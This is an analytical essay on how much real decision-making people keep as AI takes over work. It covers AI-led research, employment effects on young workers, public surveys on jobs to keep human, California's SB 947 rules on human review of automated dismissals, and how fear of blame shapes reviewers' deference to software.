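Suppose that writing code takes 60% of a team's time and reviewing it takes 40%. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the team gets only about 2.2 times as fast. Even if writing took no time, the team would be only 2.5 times as fast. The company then has a strong incentive to also speed up review, by giving people better tools or letting them review less.

The share of code that Claude writes doesn't show who decides what to build, but Anthropic has tried to measure something that comes closer. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. In Anthropic's usage, Claude can lead work while under human supervision. The company used its own models to make the ratings, and no outside body appears to have repeated them.

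The figure of 26% also measures a share of the work, so it could be the same however many of the decisions people kept. A scientist might spend a morning choosing an experiment that Claude then designs, runs and writes up over a month. She would have handed over nearly all the labour but kept the most important decision. If Claude had also proposed the experiment, and she had approved it because it sounded reasonable, she would have kept much less.

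OpenAI similarly said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that "people still set our research priorities". It also announced there that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. The Decoder reported that Anthropic also expects AI to do far more of the work in future while people keep control of its direction.

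These statements may well be accurate about who has the final say, but they leave open how much influence that person has. If AI reads last month's results, summarises them and suggests five projects, the people who pick one of the five are like the recruiter with a shortlist of ten. To find out how much its researchers decide, a company could record how often they choose a project that no AI system suggested, and whether those projects turn out better or worse than the rest.

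### Engineering without a finding

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could work without that human direction. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), they gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not find the answers online. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the questions, and the researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

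The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. AI systems do much better on tests in which the answer already exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which an AI system must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

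An agent that reproduces a paper has a known result to aim for. In open-ended research, someone has to notice that a promising approach isn't working, or that a surprising result answers a different question from the original one. This is close to what Agrawal and colleagues call opportunity judgement, the skill of spotting what is worth improving. The experiment suggests that agents were still weak at it in mid-2026, even though they could do the implementation alone.

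Two papers are a very small sample, however. The graders also had an interest in the outcome, since they had spent a long time on their own answers and might have undervalued a different approach. But few people were better placed to notice a subtle mistake. Human newcomers to the question might also fail in the same six days, so a stronger test would have them write papers too, and would not tell the graders which papers were the agents'.

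### Young workers in exposed jobs

When employers give AI the routine parts of a job, the change may appear in payrolls before it appears in studies of judgement. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen track employment in occupations whose tasks AI can do. They report that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, but they did not find that AI had displaced workers in general.

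The 19% gap compares employment in the exposed jobs with employment in the comparison group, so it doesn't show that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. The gap would be the same if employment in the exposed jobs had stayed at 100 while employment in the comparison group grew from 100 to 123. Employers can also shrink a group of young workers without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer people to replace those who turn 26 or move on.

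The pattern fits the argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that software takes over the routine work from which beginners learn. But other causes could produce a similar pattern. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and later cut back, and higher interest rates made expansion more expensive. Many of the most exposed jobs are in software, so a slump there would look like an effect of AI. Firms cutting costs also tend to stop recruiting before they dismiss experienced staff, which hurts the young most whether or not AI can do their work.

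Researchers can separate some of these explanations by comparing jobs that are more and less exposed to AI within the same firm, since a fall in sales or a rise in interest rates affects the whole firm. If beginners in the more exposed jobs still do worse, AI is more likely to be a cause. Even then, managers may have cut hiring because of what they expect AI to do, as Kulveit and colleagues feared, and payroll records would look the same even if those expectations turned out to be wrong.

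Payrolls also can't show who makes the decisions. If a firm replaces ten beginners with AI agents, its senior staff may gain influence, because they now direct work that used to pass through other people. If the firm later ran short of people able to review its code, the payroll might not show it until the senior staff retired.

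## What people want kept for humans, and what the law reserves to them

An employer can give work to software without asking anyone outside the firm, but customers may object and voters can elect people who will forbid it. In surveys, people say which decisions they want to keep for humans. These differ a good deal from the ones legislators have reserved by law so far, partly because people often have no say in buying or designing the systems used to judge them.

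### Jobs people would give to machines

In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations to separate two reasons for resisting AI. Someone may think AI does a job badly, in which case better AI should change her mind, or she may think it wrong for AI to do the job at all. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, participants rated a selection of occupations twice, first considering AI as it was and then imagining AI that did the job better than people and for less money. Friis and Riley also developed a scale for moral repugnance, the feeling that a use of AI is wrong whatever its benefits.

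People supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI and 58% with better, cheaper AI. They found it morally acceptable to automate jobs such as clerk, data entry keyer and transportation planner. According to SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a reprint of a Harvard Business School article, people were ambivalent about many of the remaining 42% or so, including bakers, sports physicians and nuclear reactor operators. They found the idea of automating about 12% of occupations strongly repugnant. These included clergy, childcare workers, therapists, funeral directors, athletes and artists, whose jobs people wanted to keep human however good the machines became.

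If all of that 12% falls within the 42%, people neither support automation nor find it repugnant in roughly 30% of occupations. Some respondents may not have believed the description they were given. Someone told to imagine a flawless reactor operator can still picture an accident, and twenty years of safe operation might reassure them more than a questionnaire did. The share of jobs that people would refuse to automate on principle may therefore be closer to 12% than to 42%.

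The public seems more concerned to keep humans for care, ceremony and performance than for the jobs that call for the most judgement about what matters. People were willing to automate the transportation planner, who has to weigh one neighbourhood's noise against another's shorter journey to work, but not the athlete. Schneier, by contrast, would keep people for decisions in which values conflict.

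The overall shares are more reliable than the result for any single occupation. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post that quotes the paper's abstract, reports 23,570 ratings in total, which is ten for each participant but only about 25 for each occupation. If 25 people answer a yes-or-no question and split about evenly, the margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points either way, so occupations such as baker or physician may be misclassified.

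### Help, but not the last word

A job involves many decisions, and people who reject a machine as a replacement may welcome it as an assistant. The Harvard Business School AI Institute lists fraud examiners among the jobs where capable AI would meet moral resistance. Yet Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) reports that 70% of Americans told Pew Research Center that AI should help detect financial crime. Both findings make sense if people want software to flag a suspicious payment and a person to decide whether to accuse someone.

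*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a later Pew survey of 3,488 adults, conducted in June 2026, on eight healthcare tasks. For each task, respondents could choose to let AI work alone, let it work with a human making the final review, or not use it. For translating for a patient, 26% would let AI work alone, 52% wanted a human to make the final review, and 12% wanted no AI. For decisions on insurance claims, only 5% would let AI work alone and 46% wanted no AI. About half or more would let AI analyse scans and laboratory tests if a person reviewed the results.

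Bad experiences with insurers might explain part of the hostility to automated claims decisions. A patient and her translator want the same thing, but an insurer saves money when it refuses a claim. People may trust the software to be accurate and still distrust the company that sets its goals. Pew did not ask people why they answered as they did, so its results don't distinguish distrust of AI from distrust of insurers.

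Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a similar pattern outside medicine. Researchers surveyed 5,154 adults in July 2026 about decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. For each decision, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final choice unsupervised, and between 45% and 54% wanted no AI involved. In hiring, 34% would let AI assist, compared with 26% in parole. The participants came from an online panel, not a random sample. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population, but people who take paid online surveys may still differ from others in their attitude to computers.

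Parole is an awkward case for this preference because the decision rests largely on a prediction, and formulas have matched or beaten people at such predictions since Meehl's day. People may not know this, or they may think a prisoner is owed a hearing before a person, even a less accurate one. The second view is a version of the claim that machines should not judge.

YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens in the spring how far they trusted AI to make ethical decisions and unbiased ones. For ethical decisions, 23% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount, and 64% not much or not at all. Trust was higher for unbiased decisions, where the figures were 32% and 56%.

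People don't seem to base these opinions on knowledge of AI. The Rutgers researchers asked people whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. People got 48% right on average, and daily users got 49%, about what they would get by guessing between two answers. But 82% of daily users said they understood the basics. People can prefer human judges without technical knowledge, just as they can prefer juries without knowing how often juries err. But this lack of knowledge makes their opinions a poor guide to where AI would do harm.

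Most of these figures come from the United States. Pew Research Center found in June 2025 that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI, and Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) note in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries surveyed. Attitudes at work may also differ between countries. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* cites a survey of managers by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, on software that assigns, monitors or evaluates work. In the United States, 90% of the managers said their firm had at least one such tool, against 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. Of these three places, the tools were therefore most common in the United States, where the public is unusually worried about AI. Managers' decisions to buy them may depend more on competitors' purchases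 or the law than on public opinion.

### From opinions to behaviour

Riley warns, in SUFE's reprint, that automation is easy to accept in a thought experiment and that people may feel differently once it happens. He and Friis did not ask participants about automating their own jobs, so an accountant, for example, could approve of automating cashiers' work without risking anything.

Opinions have also moved quickly. Among adults under 30, the share who expect AI to make patients' health worse rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026, according to Yam and colleagues, while people 65 and over became more hopeful. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% two years earlier. Political loyalty can shift opinion faster than changes in the technology do. In late 2024,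 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers they were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. Majorities in both parties still wanted strict regulation, so that preference may be more stable than confidence in the technology.

Meanwhile, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). A fifth of all adults had used one for medical advice and a tenth for emotional support. Yet Yam and colleagues found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own healthcare for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable.

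This need not be inconsistent. A woman who asks a chatbot about a rash at midnight can ignore the answer, and she has not agreed that her doctor should follow a chatbot's advice. She may also have had no human to ask. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, so using it is weak evidence of approval.

Making people pay for the human alternative would test these preferences harder than asking how comfortable they are with AI. Friis and Riley told people that the imagined AI was cheaper, but nobody had to pay for refusing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a therapist charges $120 an hour and a chatbot $2. A person who says that therapy should stay human is expressing a wish about society, and saying so costs her nothing. Paying the $120 every week would show how much she values it. If she buys the chatbot's help instead, she may still sincerely wish that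 someone else would make human therapy affordable. Researchers could give people real money and vary the price difference to see when they choose the chatbot. They would also need to hold the quality of the service constant, or they would again be measuring people's doubts about the chatbot.

Being willing to pay for a human would change little in many of the decisions that worry people most, because the person being judged doesn't choose how the decision is made. Job applicants don't choose how an employer reads applications, and prisoners don't choose their parole board. An insurer pays for the software that decides a patient's claim, and the patient's employer often chose the insurer. Demand for human service may support the wages of therapists and athletes, but people who want a human to make decisions about them mostly need the law to require it.

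### What California reserved

California now has one of the clearest examples of such a law. Its legislature first passed a broad bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he agreed employers could harm workers with unregulated software but called the bill's restrictions "overly broad". The bill would have required firms to give notice even when they used harmless tools. It would also have stopped firms from relying mainly on customers' ratings, which he thought could prevent them from rewarding good work. He added that the state's forthcoming privacy rules would address some of the same issues.

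On 30 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 947, a narrower bill with the same name, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the vetoed bill covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring, promotion and task assignment, and protected independent contractors. The new law deals mainly with discipline and dismissal, and only for employees.

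Fewer than one in ten people in the Rutgers survey would leave hiring to AI alone, but SB 947 does not stop an employer from doing so. Its main provisions don't cover the recruiter who sees ten names out of 400, though other rules do. California has separate regulations on discrimination by automated systems, and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* lists Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, New York City and Texas as places that restrict automated tools in important employment decisions.

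California does not protect the jobs themselves from automation either. A companion law, SB 951, covers mass layoffs caused wholly or largely by AI taking over the work. The employer must state in its notice how many people are losing their jobs, which functions it is automating and with what kind of technology. From 2027, a Californian firm may replace a department with software if it gives the proper notice, but it may not let software alone decide to dismiss a clerk for lateness. The dismissal rule is meant to protect people from unjustified accusations, and the notice rule to inform the public about what is happening to jobs.

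Newsom signed rules for professionals in the same session. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace the judgement of a licensed professional. ITPro adds that another law forbids lawyers from handing their core work wholly to AI. Words such as "replace" and "wholly" leave open how much the professional must contribute. A lawyer who changes one paragraph of a forty-page brief written by AI could argue that the work was not handed over wholly.

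### What the human has to do

SB 947 specifies what the human must do in more detail than most such rules. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

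The last requirement matters most for effective influence, because it makes the reviewer's conclusion binding on the employer. The analyst who may only confirm or refuse the fraud software's proposals has a similar power. Whether either of them uses it depends on the information she has and how long she has to review it.

The law lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with either the data behind the system's output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. It does not require evidence beyond that data, although PYMNTS says that managers must have it. Suppose software recommends dismissing a delivery driver for 14 late arrivals in a month. The reviewer could satisfy the law either by checking the same log or by calling the depot. Checking the log would only confirm the count, but by calling, she might learn that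 the driver was late because a broken loading bay held up every van on that route.

Earlier versions of the bill would have required more. An analysis by the California State Assembly described the bill's purpose as requiring "independent corroboration". Another, from the California Legislature, lists a ban on using customer ratings as the only or main data for employment decisions, and a right for workers to get a copy of their own data from the last 12 months. The enacted law drops the ban and gives employees a "meaningful, objective description" of the data instead of a copy. A description may be easier for the driver to understand than a file of timestamps, but he could show the file to a union official or a lawyer, who might notice that every delay began at the same depot.

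The employer must tell the driver in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system, that a human reviewed and corroborated the output, and whom he can contact. This notice comes with the decision, so it can help him contest a dismissal but not prevent one. The law gives him no right to a second decision by someone else.

It also sets no minimum time for the review, no training requirement for the reviewer, and no limit on how many cases one person may handle. If the delivery company's software recommended action against 120 drivers a month, reviewing each case for ten minutes would take 20 hours. Spending two hours on each case, to read the file and speak to the depot, would take 240 hours, or about one and a half full-time jobs. The company decides how much review time to pay for, and so largely determines how much influence its reviewer has.

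No reviewer looks at the drivers the software doesn't flag. If the software records lateness accurately but misses dangerous driving, having a person carefully check every recommendation will make the company fairer to the drivers who are flagged, but it won't make the roads safer.

### When a score is only one factor

An employer can avoid the duty to corroborate by not relying "primarily" on the software, but the statute doesn't define that word. According to the second National Law Review article, courts will probably have to define it. A firm might think it safe if the software's score counts for less than half of an employee's total, but a score's actual effect can differ greatly from its official weight.

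Suppose a company ranks its staff by a formula in which the manager's rating counts for 60% and the software's for 40%, both out of ten. Managers dislike giving bad marks to people they see every day, so they rate everybody 6 or 7, while the software's scores run from 1 to 10. The manager's rating can then change an employee's total by at most 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points. The software's can change it by 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 points, six times as much, despite its smaller weight. If the company dismisses the bottom tenth, the software's scores will determine nearly all of the dismissals.

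A court that looked only at the weights would conclude that the company relied primarily on its managers. A better test would be to remove the software's score, rank everyone again, and see how many of the same people are still at the bottom. If hardly any are, the software made the selection. The test requires the company's records, and SB 947 gives the company a reason to keep them. Once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This considerably helps dismissed workers, who would otherwise have to prove what the company's software did.

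An employer who breaks the Californian law owes $500 for each violation. If a thorough review takes three hours of a manager's time at $50 an hour, it costs $150, so a company that cared only about this penalty would save money by skipping the review unless the chance of getting caught exceeded 30%. But public prosecutors may also seek punitive damages and legal fees. The law does not create a separate right for employees to sue, but lawyers expect some to try under another Californian statute, which lets workers enforce the labour code on the state's behalf. Unions can also negotiate their own protections, since a collective agreement may waive the law if it does so explicitly and protects workers from algorithmic management.

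The law has not taken effect, so no one can yet say how it works in practice. The share of recommendations that reviewers reject won't be enough to judge it by, because a 1% rejection rate could mean excellent software or inattentive reviewers. Planting errors in the recommendations, as a bank could do to test its fraud staff, would distinguish the two. Researchers could also compare dismissals in California before and after July 2027 with those in states that have no such rule. They would have to watch for employers who stop calling their software's output a recommendation but keep using it.

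### Who takes the blame

A rule that requires a human decision also provides a human to blame. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where reviewers answer for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her comparison, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company that built it.

This can happen by accident or by design. The delivery company's reviewer, who has ten minutes for each driver, will sooner or later approve the dismissal of someone who did nothing wrong. Because she had the power to refuse, the manager who set the ten-minute limit and the supplier who wrote the software can both point to her signature. Under SB 947 the company owes the penalty, which protects her, but the law does not stop the company from disciplining her afterwards for a careless review.

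The way people behave when they supervise machines suggests that blaming the individual is often a mistake. A Straits Times column describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. They had to sit idle and then react in an instant, and when so many people fail, that arrangement deserves more attention than the individuals. The column makes a similar point about weapons. Software can multiply the number of possible targets and cut the time for a decision to minutes or seconds, and a person who must approve each target at that speed has formal authority but can barely examine the targets.

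Fear of blame also changes what people decide, and it can push them in either direction. Consider a radiologist who disagrees with her software about whether a scan shows cancer. One of them must be right. Let *p* be the chance that she is, let *O* be what it costs her personally if she overrules the software and proves wrong, and let *F* be what it costs her if she follows it and proves wrong. Overruling it costs her less on average if

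(1 − p) × O < p × F,

which means that *p* must exceed O / (O + F). If the two mistakes cost her the same, the threshold is 50%, and she sides with whichever reading is more likely to be right. That is also the best rule for her patients, if both kinds of error harm them equally.

Now suppose that when a radiologist wrongly overrides the software, the patient's lawyer can show a jury the warning she ignored, but when she wrongly follows it, she can say that she did what the machine advised. If the penalty for the first error (*O*) is 100 and the penalty for the second (*F*) is 40, the threshold for overriding rises to 100 / 140, or about 71%. A radiologist who is 65% sure of her own reading will therefore sign the software's, and the patient will get the less likely diagnosis, recorded as a doctor's.

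If a court or licensing board instead treated deferring to software as abandoning her duty, *F* might be 150. The threshold would fall to 40%, and she would sometimes insist on a reading she thought was probably wrong. Laws like AB 1979, which forbid AI to replace professional judgement, could encourage this, as do the malpractice policies that exclude diagnoses made by software alone.

The costs in this example are invented, but the bail judges who faced re-election showed that the pressure to defer is real. A manager who reviews dismissals has a similar problem. If she clears a driver the software marked as dangerous and he injures someone the next week, the company will have a record that she ignored the warning. If she approves the dismissal of a safe driver, he will probably find another job and nobody will learn that she was wrong.

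An employer or a hospital can reduce this imbalance by judging reviewers on how they reached a decision rather than how it turned out. It could protect someone who recorded a sensible reason for overruling the software, even if the software proved right, and question someone who approved 400 recommendations without opening a file. This would bring *O* and *F* closer together. But staff might then learn to write reasons that only sound sensible, with AI's help, and an inspector would have to read enough of the files to tell these from real ones.

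The Straits Times points to airlines as having handled some of these problems better. Pilots train on the different modes of their automation and how each can fail, and airlines encourage them to fly by hand occasionally. This gives them practice at the work they may have to take back, which the delivery company's reviewer lacks. Airlines pay for this partly because crashes are public and extremely expensive. A wrongful dismissal costs the delivery company little and usually attracts no attention, so it has much less reason to pay for a reviewer who could recognise one.
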